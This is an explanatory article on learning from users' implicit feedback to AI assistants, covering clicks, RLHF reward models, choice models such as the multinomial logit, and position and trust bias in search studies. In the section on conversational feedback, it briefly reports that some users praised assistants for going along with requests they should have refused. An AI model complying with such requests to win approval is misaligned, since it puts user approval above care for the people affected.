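# Learning from which recommendation a user picks: implicit feedback for AI assistants

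## What an assistant can observe after it makes a recommendation

Implicit feedback is evidence about a recommendation that comes from what the user does next, without asking the user for a judgment. Search engines have relied on it since the early 2000s. Developers of AI assistants (chat programs built on large language models) now want to use it too, to check whether their assistants are helpful and to train better ones.

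Suppose a user asks an assistant where to have dinner. The assistant lists five restaurants, each with a link and a short description, and the user opens the link to the third, a Thai restaurant. A developer can record that click, even though the user has offered no opinion. Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as pressing a thumbs-up button or giving the list four stars.

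Suppose an assistant recommends five restaurants and the user clicks on the Thai one. That click is the user's pick. A pick can also be a purchase, an accepted line of code, or a reply such as "the third one sounds good". The five restaurants are the shown set, meaning everything the user could have picked. A developer needs to record both, because a pick compares one option with the others shown. If the other four restaurants were steakhouses, the click is little evidence of whether the user prefers Thai food to Vietnamese, and no evidence about a sixth restaurant that the assistant left out.

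### The traces a user leaves

Researchers listed behaviours worth recording long before chat assistants existed. In *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems* (1998), Oard and Kim asked whether observing these behaviours could replace ratings, and sorted them by whether the user examines an item, keeps it, or refers to it elsewhere. Kelly and Teevan surveyed thirty papers in *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference* (2003) and added a category for things users write themselves. Most of these behaviours can still appear in an assistant's logs, along with some that are possible only in conversation.

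| What the user does | What it might indicate | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a link | The description sounded worth a look | Curiosity, or the link's place in the list |
| Accepts a suggestion, such as a line of code | It is close enough to use | The user plans to rewrite it in a minute |
| Copies part of the answer | The user has a use for it elsewhere | The user wants to check it against another source |
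| Edits the answer | It was partly right, and the edits mark where it was wrong | House style or personal habit |
| Buys or books | The item is worth money to the user | Nothing else was free on Friday |
| Rephrases the request | The answer missed the point | The user has only now worked out what to ask for |
| Leaves | The user has what they came for | The user gave up |

Intuitions about which of these behaviours matter are sometimes wrong. In one study that Kelly and Teevan describe, eight people read and rated about 8,000 newsgroup articles over six weeks. As expected, they spent longer on the articles they found interesting, but whether they saved or copied an article was unrelated to their interest in it. In another study, 75 students used a custom browser, and their ratings of pages were related to time on the page and total scrolling but not to the number of mouse clicks. These studies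 of reading are small and old, so they don't settle what a copied answer means today, but they suggest that a developer should test a signal against people's stated judgments before trusting it.

Spending is probably a better guide. Oard and Kim counted purchases as extremely strong evidence of value where each item has its own price. They also noted that clear negative evidence is harder to find, and gave deletion as an example. When a mail program keeps every message by default, deleting one suggests that the user values it less than the rest. A list of restaurants has no delete button, so the log is the same whether the user disliked the four places they didn't open or never read about them.

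### Why developers want these signals

An alternative is to ask people what they think. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 had a way to give feedback, most commonly a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down.

Few people press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. One figure in circulation is 1 to 3% of users, but it is weakly sourced. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) takes it from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which cites a 2024 guide on the blog of Nebuly, a software vendor. A direct measurement at Google also found a low rate. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google software developers who used an in-house coding assistant fairly regularly. The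 developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%, and 2% of conversations included a rating.

Rating an answer interrupts the user's work, and much of the benefit goes to the company. Nam and colleagues attribute the scarcity of ratings to users' lack of motivation to interrupt themselves. Asking more often may backfire, since Chang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for feedback can lower satisfaction. *DRIFT* also reports that the people who do rate often hold extreme opinions, so their ratings may not represent other users' views.

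Even when a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it can be unclear what they are rating. Frik and colleagues worked with eBay and asked eBay staff and 13 users about feedback buttons. When an answer combined generated text with recommended listings, people disagreed about whether the thumbs underneath applied to the listings, to the text and listings together, or to the feature as a whole. A thumbs-down under the five restaurants would have the same problem, whereas a click on the third restaurant is at least about that restaurant.

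Developers want these signals for training as well as monitoring. A learning system adjusts itself to increase a number called its reward. For a restaurant assistant, the reward could be as crude as one point whenever a user opens a link. Chat assistants usually need a more flexible reward, because developers want to score any answer the assistant might write, including answers no user has seen yet. They therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how good a response is, and then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

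RLHF has mostly used explicit human feedback, in which raters score answers or choose between two of them. This is expensive, and the rater is often not the person who asked the question. In a research post about its Copilot assistant, Microsoft compared several ways of predicting whether a user had given a conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Its own method, which prompts GPT-4 to apply a checklist of signs of satisfaction, had a weighted F1 score of 77.4 out of 100 (a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms). An open-source RLHF reward model scored 17.8. Microsoft attributes the gap to such reward models learning from other people's judgments, which may differ from the user's own. Other differences between the methods could account for part of the gap, but the result is a decent argument for learning from users themselves.

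In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train reward models on implicit signals such as clicks, copies and skips. They caution that the same behaviour should be weighted differently depending on the task. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from a casual chat, even one they enjoyed.

To learn from picks, an assistant also has to vary what it shows. If it recommends only restaurants that users clicked on in the past, it collects no data on the others and may never recommend a good new one. Exploration means showing uncertain options to learn how users respond to them. A user who gets one of these recommendations may have a worse meal as a result.

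### From marked documents to conversation

The oldest version of this idea, relevance feedback, asks users to mark whether some of the documents returned by a search are relevant, then uses their answers to revise the search. *The Rocchio (1971) algorithm*, a textbook page on the classic method, credits Gerard Salton's SMART retrieval system with popularising the method around 1970. The method treats the query and every document as a list of numbers, roughly one weight per word. It then moves the query toward the average of the documents marked relevant and away from the average of those marked irrelevant. If the documents were restaurant descriptions, marking a Thai restaurant as relevant would add weight to words like "noodles", and the next search would return more restaurants like it.

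Marking documents worked, but Kelly and Teevan noted that it requires effort from users, who can't always see the benefit. Thumbs ratings have the same drawback now. Clicks avoided this extra work. Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), proposed training the ranking of search results on the clicks already in search logs instead of on relevance judgments from experts, which were difficult and expensive to get. Web search suited this method unusually well because every results page lists separate items, and the engine can log which ones the user opened and for how long. More use produced more data and better rankings, which drew more use.

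Chat assistants often have no record of which recommendation the user picked. Suppose the assistant answers the dinner question with a paragraph that recommends the Thai place and mentions two others. The user reads it, closes the window and walks to the restaurant. The recommendation succeeded, but the log doesn't record a pick. Chang and colleagues observe that many chat systems get very few clicks, because users seldom follow the links, and that it is unclear how to interpret the clicks that do occur. Similarly, a code-completion tool can count how many completions the programmer accepts, but Nam and colleagues point out that this measure doesn't carry over to a chat assistant, whose users need not accept anything.

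*NExT-Search* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI search tools split a question into smaller searches, retrieve passages and write an answer, but receive feedback only on the final answer. If that feedback is negative, the developer cannot tell whether the tool searched for the wrong thing, found out-of-date pages or summarised good pages badly. When an answer recommends a single restaurant instead of listing several, the user also has little to compare it with, so accepting it reveals less about their preferences than choosing it from five would.

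In a conversation, unlike on a results page, an assistant can observe the user's next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, divide feedback into one positive kind, praise, and four negative kinds. A user can rephrase the request, point out an error, point it out and say how to fix it, or ask for information that the answer lacked. "No, somewhere with outdoor tables" would be a correction, and a fairly informative one, because it includes a reason, which a click can't.

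How common such messages are depends heavily on what one counts. Nam and colleagues looked only for emotional tone and found it in about 8% of turns, some thirteen times as many as had thumbs ratings. Negative turns outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. *DRIFT* draws on almost 89,000 ChatGPT conversations that GPT-4 labelled for satisfaction, of which 12% showed dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. Liu and colleagues count any request to repair or complete the previous answer, however polite. By that broad definition, the user's second message contained feedback in 30 of the 34 conversations they labelled by hand from one public dataset. Although that last sample is tiny, all three sources suggest that complaints and repairs far outnumber praise, presumably because users have to ask for a better answer but can leave without saying they are satisfied.

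The messages can also be hard to interpret. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on coding conversations, tells its labeling model to count thanks as positive only when they clearly refer to the usefulness of the previous answer. Even sincere praise can be a misleading sign of a good answer. Liu and colleagues examined what people had asked for just before praising an assistant and found that some were praising it for going along with requests it should have refused.

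Other researchers look for nonverbal signals. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 paid online workers as they read chatbot answers. When two answers appeared side by side, a model given only the text predicted which one the worker preferred 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised that to 64%, a modest improvement. Collecting such data clearly intrudes on users' privacy, as the researchers acknowledge.

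### Three questions about one pick

In the Thai restaurant example, the log records almost everything the user did. The user opened the third of five links at a certain time and perhaps kept the page open for two minutes. Even this record has gaps because, as Kelly and Teevan point out, a user may not be looking at an item the whole time it is on the screen.

A developer has to infer momentary intent, which is what the user wanted on that occasion. A user who opened a recommendation for a Thai restaurant may have wanted Thai food. The restaurant may also have been the only one near the cinema, or the user may have opened the recommendation to rule it out. Position bias, the tendency to pick an item because of its place in the list, could also have influenced the choice.

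A lasting preference is a taste or priority that holds across occasions and predicts later choices. Someone who wanted Thai food one Friday because a visiting friend loves it had a clear momentary intent but may have no lasting preference for it. The distinction dates back to relevance feedback, which Kelly and Teevan describe as serving two separate purposes: improving the current search and building a long-term profile of the user's interests.

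Which of these questions a developer has to answer depends on how the pick will be used. An assistant suggesting a second restaurant the same evening needs only a reasonable guess at what the user wants right then. A reward model trained on a million people's picks can tolerate many wrong guesses about individuals, as long as the errors roughly cancel out. Errors that skew everyone's picks the same way, such as those from position bias, won't cancel out however many people use the assistant. A stored note that a user likes Thai food is even more vulnerable to error, because it concerns one person and may be based on a single click.

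## How a pick is turned into a training signal

To learn from the user's click on the Thai restaurant, a system has to turn it into numbers. The usual approach gives each restaurant a score, which economists call its utility, and adjusts the scores so that the model assigns a higher probability to the user's pick. Developers can set this up in several ways, and each treats the other four restaurants differently. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume for now that the user read all five descriptions and that the order of the list didn't affect the pick.

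### Three ways to encode the same pick

A developer can label the Thai restaurant 1 and each of the others 0. The model then learns to predict each label separately, usually with the logistic function, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + \exp(-u))$, which converts any utility $u$ into a probability between 0 and 1. A utility of 0 gives 50%. This method treats each unpicked restaurant as if the assistant had offered it alone and the user had turned it down.

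Giving every unpicked restaurant a 0 infers much more than the user's pick shows. The user wanted one dinner, so four of the five restaurants were bound to get a 0 however good they were. A ramen bar that the user would easily have picked over four steakhouses still gets a 0 if the Thai place beside it looks slightly better.

*BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) describes a further problem for recommenders that learn from a whole catalogue, such as an online shop's. These recommenders label every product the user hasn't bought as 0, which mixes products the user doesn't want with products the user might buy later. The shop needs to rank these same products, but a model flexible enough to fit the labels perfectly would predict 0 for all of them, so it couldn't rank them. Such models work in practice only because developers stop them from fitting the data too closely.

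The alternative that Rendle and colleagues propose is to train on comparisons. The pick becomes four statements, one for each restaurant that the Thai place beat. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\exp(u_i) + \exp(u_j)} = \sigma(u_i - u_j)$$

Two options with equal utilities each have a 50% chance of being picked, and a lead of 1 raises the higher option's chance to about 73%. Training reduces the logistic loss, $-\log \sigma(u_i - u_j)$, where $i$ is the option the user picked and $j$ is the other. The loss is 0.69 when the utilities are equal and shrinks towards zero as the picked option's lead grows. If the model gives the other option the higher utility, the loss increases with the gap between them.

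Comparisons require fewer assumptions about the unpicked restaurants than labels do. The user preferred the Thai place to each of them, but any of them could still be excellent, and the pick doesn't rank the four against each other. Rendle and colleagues found that training on comparisons produced better rankings than the standard training methods for the same kinds of model. According to *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (2021), the approach became popular among recommender researchers because it does well at choosing the top few items. A developer who uses it for an assistant should compare the pick only with the other options the assistant showed. *BPR* compares it with everything in the catalogue that the user hasn't picked, which for the dinner list would include restaurants the assistant never showed.

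Splitting a pick into pairwise comparisons also overcounts the evidence. Rendle and colleagues assume that each pair's outcome is independent of the others, which can't be true when all four pairs come from one click. If the five restaurants were equally attractive, the Thai place would have a one-in-five chance of being picked, but treating the four pairs as independent coin flips puts that chance at one in sixteen.

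To avoid this, a developer can model the pick as a single choice from the whole shown set. The standard formula is the multinomial logit:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j)}$$

The sum runs over every item in the set, including the picked one. With only two items, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Machine-learning researchers call the general formula softmax, and Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multinomial Logits in $O(n \log n)$ time*, note that it also describes how language models choose their next token (a word or piece of a word). Applying it here means assuming that all four unpicked restaurants were real alternatives and that none appealed to the user more than the picked one on this occasion. A restaurant that closes on Fridays doesn't belong in the set, because skipping it wasn't a judgment of its food.

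If the multinomial logit is correct, comparisons should lead to the same utilities as whole-set choices, given enough picks. This follows from a result in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, in which the economist Daniel McFadden studied how people choose a home when a city has too many dwellings to list. He showed that, under the multinomial logit, a researcher can estimate the utilities from the chosen dwelling plus a random sample of the others. The sample can be as small as one dwelling, and then the formula for each choice is exactly Bradley-Terry. Using all four comparisons from a single pick mainly exaggerates how much that pick shows.

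### One update, step by step

Suppose all five restaurants start with a utility of 0. Since exp(0) is 1, the multinomial logit gives each a 20% chance of being picked. The user then picks the Thai place.

Training changes the utilities in the direction that most quickly raises the log of the probability of that pick. This direction is the gradient. Its component for each restaurant is 1 if the user picked it or 0 if not, minus the probability the model gave it. The Thai place gets 1 − 0.2 = +0.8, and each of the others gets 0 − 0.2 = −0.2.

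The developer multiplies the gradient by a step size to control how far each pick moves the model. With a step size of 0.5, the Thai place's utility rises to 0.4 and the others fall to −0.1. Since exp(0.4) is about 1.49 and exp(−0.1) about 0.905, the Thai place's new chance is 1.49 / (1.49 + 4 × 0.905), or about 29%. Each of the others falls to just under 18%.

If the user picks the Thai place from the same list again, the gradient for it is only 1 − 0.29 = +0.71, and its chance rises to about 39%. The more likely a pick already was under the model, the less it changes the model. A pick with a 95% chance would hardly change it.

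The same click produces different gradients under the three encodings, even when every utility starts at 0.

| Encoding | What it treats the other four restaurants as | Gradient for the Thai place | Gradient for each other restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Four separate failures | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Comparisons, added together | Four losers to the Thai place, possibly still good | +2.0 | −0.5 |
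| Choice from the whole set | Four available alternatives, none more appealing that evening | +0.8 | −0.2 |

With comparisons and a step size of 0.5, the Thai place would jump to about 47% after one click. A developer can make the jump smaller by averaging the four comparisons instead of adding them. With labels, four restaurants' scores go down and only one goes up, so the average score of the list falls even if the user was delighted with it.

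Real systems usually compute each restaurant's utility with a model instead of storing it as a separate number that training can adjust independently. Rendle and colleagues, for example, describe a model that has a list of numbers for each user and each item. To score an item for a user, it multiplies their two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A reward model based on a language model would compute the score from the text of the request and the answer. In both cases, training uses the gradient to adjust the numbers inside the model, so one pick can also change the scores of restaurants that weren't recommended.

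A single update settles very little, so a developer needs many picks. Chierichetti and colleagues studied how many are needed when a system can choose which items to show and the goal is to predict choices accurately for every possible list. They proved that showing two items at a time is enough, and that longer lists wouldn't reduce the number of picks by more than a constant factor. If each new pair can depend on earlier picks, the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of items (strictly, $n \log n$ for $n$ items). If the developer must fix all the pairs in advance, it grows roughly with the square of the number of items. This favors choosing which items to show as the data comes in, although the proofs assume that people choose exactly as the multinomial logit describes.

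They also show why a model that predicts picks well for one list can predict them badly for another. In their example, adapted here to restaurants, a favourite gets 90% of picks and two others get 5% each. A model that estimates 90%, 7.5% and 2.5% is nearly right about the full list. But if the favourite closes for the night, the model predicts a 75–25 split between the other two, when the true split is 50–50. To find this mistake, the developer needs picks from lists that leave out the favourite.

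### What the order of several picks adds

A user may pick more than one item. Someone planning two dinners might save the Thai place first and the ramen bar second. The Plackett-Luce model treats this as a choice from all five restaurants followed by a choice from the remaining four, and multiplies the two probabilities. If all five restaurants start with a score of 0, the probability of this sequence is 1/5 × 1/4, or 5%.

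The second pick adds its own gradient. The Thai place is no longer available, so its gradient from that choice is 0. The ramen bar gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and the remaining three get −0.25 each. The gradients from both choices add up to +0.8 for the Thai place, +0.55 for the ramen bar and −0.45 for each of the rest. With the same step size of 0.5, the model would predict about 29% for the Thai place, 25% for the ramen bar and 15% for each of the others. With the first pick alone, the ramen bar would have had the same probability as the other three.

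Applying Plackett-Luce to the order of clicks works if the user takes items in order of preference, but users also open links to compare them. Suppose the user opens the Thai place, goes back, opens the ramen bar and books a table there. Plackett-Luce would rank the Thai place first, although the booking shows that the user preferred the ramen bar after seeing both. The user may have opened the second link because the first was disappointing. If someone opens all five links from top to bottom, the order of clicks mostly reflects the order in which they read the list.

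The reading can also fail when the first pick changes what the user wants next. A shopper who has just bought a phone may pick a phone case next, but that doesn't mean the case was their second choice when they picked the phone. Someone who has just booked a Thai dinner for Friday may not want Thai food again on Saturday.

A developer can avoid some of these mistakes by deciding which action counts as the pick. If booking data is available, the developer can treat the booked restaurant as the pick and compare it only with the others the user opened. This provides no information about the restaurants the user never opened. Search researchers have used a compromise that treats a clicked result as preferred only over the unclicked results above it, since the user probably saw those. This depends on people reading the list from the top down.

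### Why a pick can't show that the list was good

In the worked update, the Thai place's probability rose from 20% to 29%. The increase would have been the same whether the user was thrilled to find it or disliked all five restaurants and chose the least bad, because both cases produce the same log entry and therefore the same gradient.

Collecting more picks won't reveal the absolute level of the utilities. Adding 10 to all five utilities in the multinomial logit multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction by exp(10), which cancels out, so every probability stays the same. Bradley-Terry has the same property because it uses only the difference $u_i - u_j$. The econometrics textbook chapter *Multiple Choice* explains that only differences between alternatives are identified, meaning that the data can determine them. Researchers usually fix one option's utility at 0 and read the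 others relative to it.

The scale of the utilities is arbitrary as well. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) uses a version of Bradley-Terry that multiplies the difference in utility by a number representing how consistently people choose. Doubling that number and halving every utility leaves the predictions unchanged. A 73% preference for one restaurant over another could therefore come from a large difference in utility and inconsistent choices, or from a small difference and more consistent choices.

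Their experiment also shows how a system can score well on such a scale without giving good answers. An assistant answered each tutoring question in two of six teaching styles, and a simulated student, a language model playing a written role, picked one of the answers. As a check, two of the researchers judged 204 of the comparisons. The simulated students agreed with them 74% and 73% of the time, slightly more often than the two researchers agreed with each other. Puech and colleagues scored each method by how far the answers it showed fell short of the best of the six. Their own method, which uses earlier students' picks to better predict new ones, removed 44 to 48% of the avoidable shortfall that results from showing styles at random.

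On this scale, the best of the six styles always scores 1, even if all six answers would leave the student confused. That is reasonable for choosing among six fixed styles, but a perfect score doesn't show that any of the tutoring was good. Reward models trained only on comparisons between answers to the same question have a similar limitation. Adding the same amount to the scores of all the answers to one question wouldn't change how well the model fits the data, so a score of 3 on one question may not mean the same as a 3 on another.

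Labels do not always solve this, even though a model trained on them predicts an actual rate of picks. If every user picks exactly one restaurant from a list of five, the average label is 0.2 whether the lists are wonderful or terrible.

To learn whether a list was good, a developer needs to compare it with something outside the list. One option is a "none of these" button with its utility fixed at 0. If a user opens the Thai restaurant when that button is available, the developer can infer that the restaurant looked better to them than rejecting the whole list. This is weak evidence that the list was good, since someone who is hungry at nine on a Friday evening may accept a mediocre option. Counting every closed window as "none of these" would be a mistake, because satisfied users often leave without clicking anything.

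### When the list contains near-duplicates

The multinomial logit also makes an assumption about how people choose between similar options. In *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, Train (2009) splits the utility of each option into a part the researcher can model and an unknown part treated as random. For the Thai place, the unknown part might include a visiting friend's love of Thai food. The person picks the option with the highest total. The logit formula follows if the unknown parts have an extreme value distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, and are independent across options.

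Independence means that adding or removing other options can't change the odds between two that remain, because dividing the formula for one by the formula for the other leaves $\exp(u_i - u_j)$, which doesn't depend on anything else in the set. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce made this property, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the starting point of his 1959 theory of choice. *Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation*, from the manual for the statistics package Stata, gives an example in which people are twice as likely to drive as to walk. If a new bus takes 25% of trips, driving must fall to 50% and walking to 25% to keep the ratio at two to one.

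The property makes it much easier to predict what will happen when a new option appears, and the predictions can be good. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that his team used a multinomial logit to forecast demand for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before it opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. His team forecast 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden admitted that this was partly luck, because the team had overestimated how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would still take the bus. A model that ignores how similar buses and trains are would be expected to predict too many bus trips, although McFadden didn't give that explanation.

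In the standard counterexample, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. Presumably half the commuters will still drive, and the rest will split between the two buses. But the multinomial logit has to keep the odds between the car and the blue bus even, so it predicts that the share who drive will fall from a half to a third, with a third taking each bus.

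The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, using a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony instead of vehicles. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, used a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. If people were evenly split when offered the pony and one bicycle, he expected half to choose the pony when offered all three and a quarter to choose each bicycle. He concluded that no model can predict this if it uses only each option's average score and ignores how similar the options are. A reward model that gives each restaurant a single score and feeds the scores into a softmax has this limitation.

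A multinomial logit can underestimate an option's appeal when the assistant lists it with similar options, as assistants often do. Suppose half of all users want Thai food and half want steak, and the assistant lists four nearly identical Thai restaurants and one steakhouse. The steakhouse gets 50% of the picks, and the Thai restaurants split the other half, getting 12.5% each. A multinomial logit fitted to those picks would estimate that the steakhouse is four times as attractive as any one of the Thai restaurants. For a list with the steakhouse and only one Thai restaurant, it would predict that 80% of users pick the steakhouse, when the true figure is 50%.

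Nested logit, a repair that McFadden develops in his work on housing, puts similar options in a group and adds a number $s$ for how similar they are. For a steakhouse (1) and two branches of the same Thai restaurant (2 and 3), the chance of picking the steakhouse is

$$P(1) = \frac{\exp(u_1)}{\exp(u_1) + \left[\exp\left(\frac{u_2}{1-s}\right) + \exp\left(\frac{u_3}{1-s}\right)\right]^{1-s}}$$

If all three utilities are 0, this simplifies to $1/(1 + 2^{1-s})$. When $s$ is 0, the steakhouse's probability is a third, as in the ordinary logit. The probability rises to 41% when $s$ is 0.5 and approaches 50% as $s$ approaches 1, because the two branches then count as a single option. A developer can estimate $s$ from the data but has to choose the groups first. Grouping is easy for two branches of one restaurant but harder for a Thai place that resembles the ramen bar in price and the steakhouse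 in location.

Mixed logit instead lets utilities differ from person to person and averages the multinomial logit probabilities over all users. Suppose half the users give Thai restaurants a utility of 3 and steakhouses 0, and the other half do the reverse. With one restaurant of each kind, the steakhouse gets 50% of picks. Adding a second Thai restaurant reduces that to about 47%, while a single logit would predict 33%. Each user's odds between any two restaurants stay fixed, but the second Thai restaurant takes most of its picks from the first because the same people like both.

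McFadden and Train (2000) proved in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate arbitrarily closely any model in which people choose the option with the highest utility. The theorem doesn't specify how to describe the variation between people or how complicated the description has to be. Mixed logit also needs more data, since one user's pick isn't enough to estimate how tastes vary across a population. Train notes that when the same people choose repeatedly, mixed logit can also allow unknown influences on a person's choices to persist over time, which standard logit can't.

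### When a worse option helps a better one

Neither repair can explain the decoy effect. Suppose the Thai place is a 10-minute walk away and rated 4.3, while the steakhouse is 25 minutes away and rated 4.7. The assistant adds a noodle bar that is 15 minutes away and rated 4.1. The noodle bar is farther away and rated lower than the Thai place, but it is closer than the steakhouse. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found that adding an option like this can make people more likely to choose the one that is better in both respects, here the Thai place.

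This contradicts regularity as well as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Regularity is economists' term for the property that adding an option never increases the picks another option gets. It holds if each user picks the restaurant with the highest utility and those utilities don't depend on the list, because anyone who prefers the Thai place to both the steakhouse and the noodle bar would also have preferred it to the steakhouse alone. Nested logit and mixed logit both have this property, however much tastes vary, so refining either model won't produce a decoy effect.

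A learning system that ignores the effect will mistake the noodle bar's influence for a preference for the Thai place. Suppose the noodle bar gets almost no picks, but its presence on the list raises the Thai place's share from 50% to 60%. A multinomial logit fitted to those picks would give the Thai place a utility about 0.4 higher than the steakhouse's. It would then predict a 60–40 split even on lists without the noodle bar, where users are evenly divided.

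McFadden and Train mention a more flexible model, called "mother logit", in which an option's score can depend on the features of everything else on the list. It can represent the effect of a decoy because it doesn't assume that people maximise a fixed utility. But the Thai place's score can then change from list to list, so a developer can no longer treat a pick as evidence about a single fixed score for the restaurant.

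## How order, trust and wording shape what people pick

A multinomial logit treats a pick as if the user had read every option and compared them on their merits. Real users skip some options, and the order and wording of the list influence how they judge the rest.

Much of the evidence on order comes from web search. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked students' eye movements on Google to compare what they clicked with what they had looked at. The first round included 34 Cornell undergraduates, with usable eye-tracking data for 29. Every participant searched for answers to the same ten questions, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York or the homepage of a statistician called Michael Jordan.

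Another 22 students then answered the same questions, and 16 of them had usable eye data. Some saw Google's normal results, some saw the top two swapped, and some saw the whole page in reverse order. None of them suspected that the results had been manipulated. Five other people judged how promising the results looked. For the first round, they saw each page's results in shuffled order.

### What people look at before they click

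The students mostly read from the top down. They looked at the first two results almost immediately and about equally often, and got to the third noticeably later. They paid much less attention to results below about the sixth, which usually required scrolling.

The Thai restaurant was third on its list, so clicks on the third result are the closest comparison. Before clicking the third result, students had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74%, but the fourth only 48% and the fifth 22%. The eye tracker missed some glances, since it recorded a look at the clicked result in only 96% of these cases. Even so, if people read restaurant lists the same way, the user who opened the Thai place probably never read about the fifth restaurant, so lowering its score would wrongly treat it as rejected.

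Chat answers often have no numbered ranks, but in their webcam recordings, Chang and colleagues found that readers still gave more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. When two answers appeared side by side, people concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand one and the top middle of the left-hand one. A restaurant in the last sentence of a long paragraph probably gets less attention than one in the first, although the recordings measured reading and not which item people picked.

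### Trust bias and quality bias

Attention can't explain all of the advantage of being first, because the students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. To check whether Google's first result was better, Joachims and colleagues compared the second group's clicks on the top two results with the judges' opinions of those results. The table counts results pages, and each student saw several.

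| Google's ranking | Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second | Clicked both | Clicked neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Normal | Neither | 9 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| Top two swapped | Neither | 11 | 3 | 0 | 36 |

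When students clicked only one of the top two results, they usually chose the first, even when the second was better. With the normal ranking, they chose the better result 19 times out of 20 when it was first, but only 2 times out of 7 when it was second. The pattern was similar when the researchers swapped the two results. The judges preferred the second result on 36 of those pages, and students clicked only the first result on 10 of them and only the second on 7. When the judges rated the two results equally, the first got 20 clicks and the second got 4 across both rankings.

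Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, meaning that people click the first result partly because they believe the search engine puts the best one there. The counts are small, and are better evidence that position matters than of why it matters. Someone who opens the first result that looks good enough would behave similarly even without trusting Google. Two earlier experiments that Joachims and colleagues cite found that people tend to click a promising link before looking at the others. The distinction matters for an assistant because trust should grow as its reputation improves, while a habit of taking the first acceptable option would affect any list.

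If an assistant usually ranks restaurants well, its order is useful information, and users can sensibly trust it. But a pick based on that trust partly reflects the assistant's own ranking. A developer who counts such a pick as independent confirmation will make the assistant more confident in its ranking merely because users followed it.

The reversed pages revealed a second problem, which Joachims and colleagues call quality bias. When the top results were worse, students clicked less often (0.64 clicks per search instead of 0.80) and further down the page. They also settled for worse results. For clicks in the top five positions, the judges' average ranking of the clicked result was 3.27 on reversed pages and 2.67 on the others, with 1 as the best. This is evidence that people sometimes pick the least bad option from a poor list.

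### Which comparisons survive

Because of these biases, Joachims and colleagues argue against treating a click as a sign that a result is good. They recommend comparisons instead, such as the rule from the previous section that a clicked result is preferred to the unclicked ones above it. If someone clicks the first, third and fifth results, the third is preferred to the second, and the fifth to both the second and the fourth. This skip-above rule doesn't apply to results below the last click.

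In the first group, the rule agreed with the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Agreement was similar, at 83.0%, on the reversed pages, where the ranking was bad. This makes sense because the rule only counts cases where a student passed over a result Google had placed higher.

If we apply the rule to the dinner list, we infer that the user preferred the Thai place to the first two restaurants, but nothing about how it compares with the fourth and fifth. The rule discards a lot of data, because the first item usually gets the most clicks and a click on it produces no comparisons.

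Assuming that a clicked result also beats the unclicked one just below it recovers some of that data, but the existing ranking can make this rule look more accurate than it is. The rule agreed with the judges 84.1% of the time in the first group, more often than skip-above did. But Google's ranking was already decent, so a user who blindly clicked the first result every time would have produced 62.4% agreement. On the reversed pages, where agreeing with the ranking no longer helps, the rule's agreement fell to 70.0%. Developers therefore have reason to be wary of any rule that looks accurate mainly because it confirms the existing order.

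When someone opens several links, the order of the clicks is also a poor guide to which result is best. Joachims and colleagues tested whether later clicks land on better results, since the user has learned more by then. The judges agreed in 67% of cases in the first group and 47% in the second. Treating the first pick as the favourite, as in a Plackett-Luce model, assumes the opposite, so it would have matched the judges' view only 33% and 53% of the time.

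How often later clicks were better also depended on the quality of the ranking. They were better in 75% of cases on normal pages but only 29% on reversed ones, although the margins of error exceed 25 points because there were few such cases. Joachims and colleagues suspect that students who saw reversed pages read more before their first click, so their first choice was already good. When the judges assessed the full web pages instead of Google's short descriptions, the later click was better 64% of the time. That fits a user who opens the ramen bar because the Thai place's page was disappointing.

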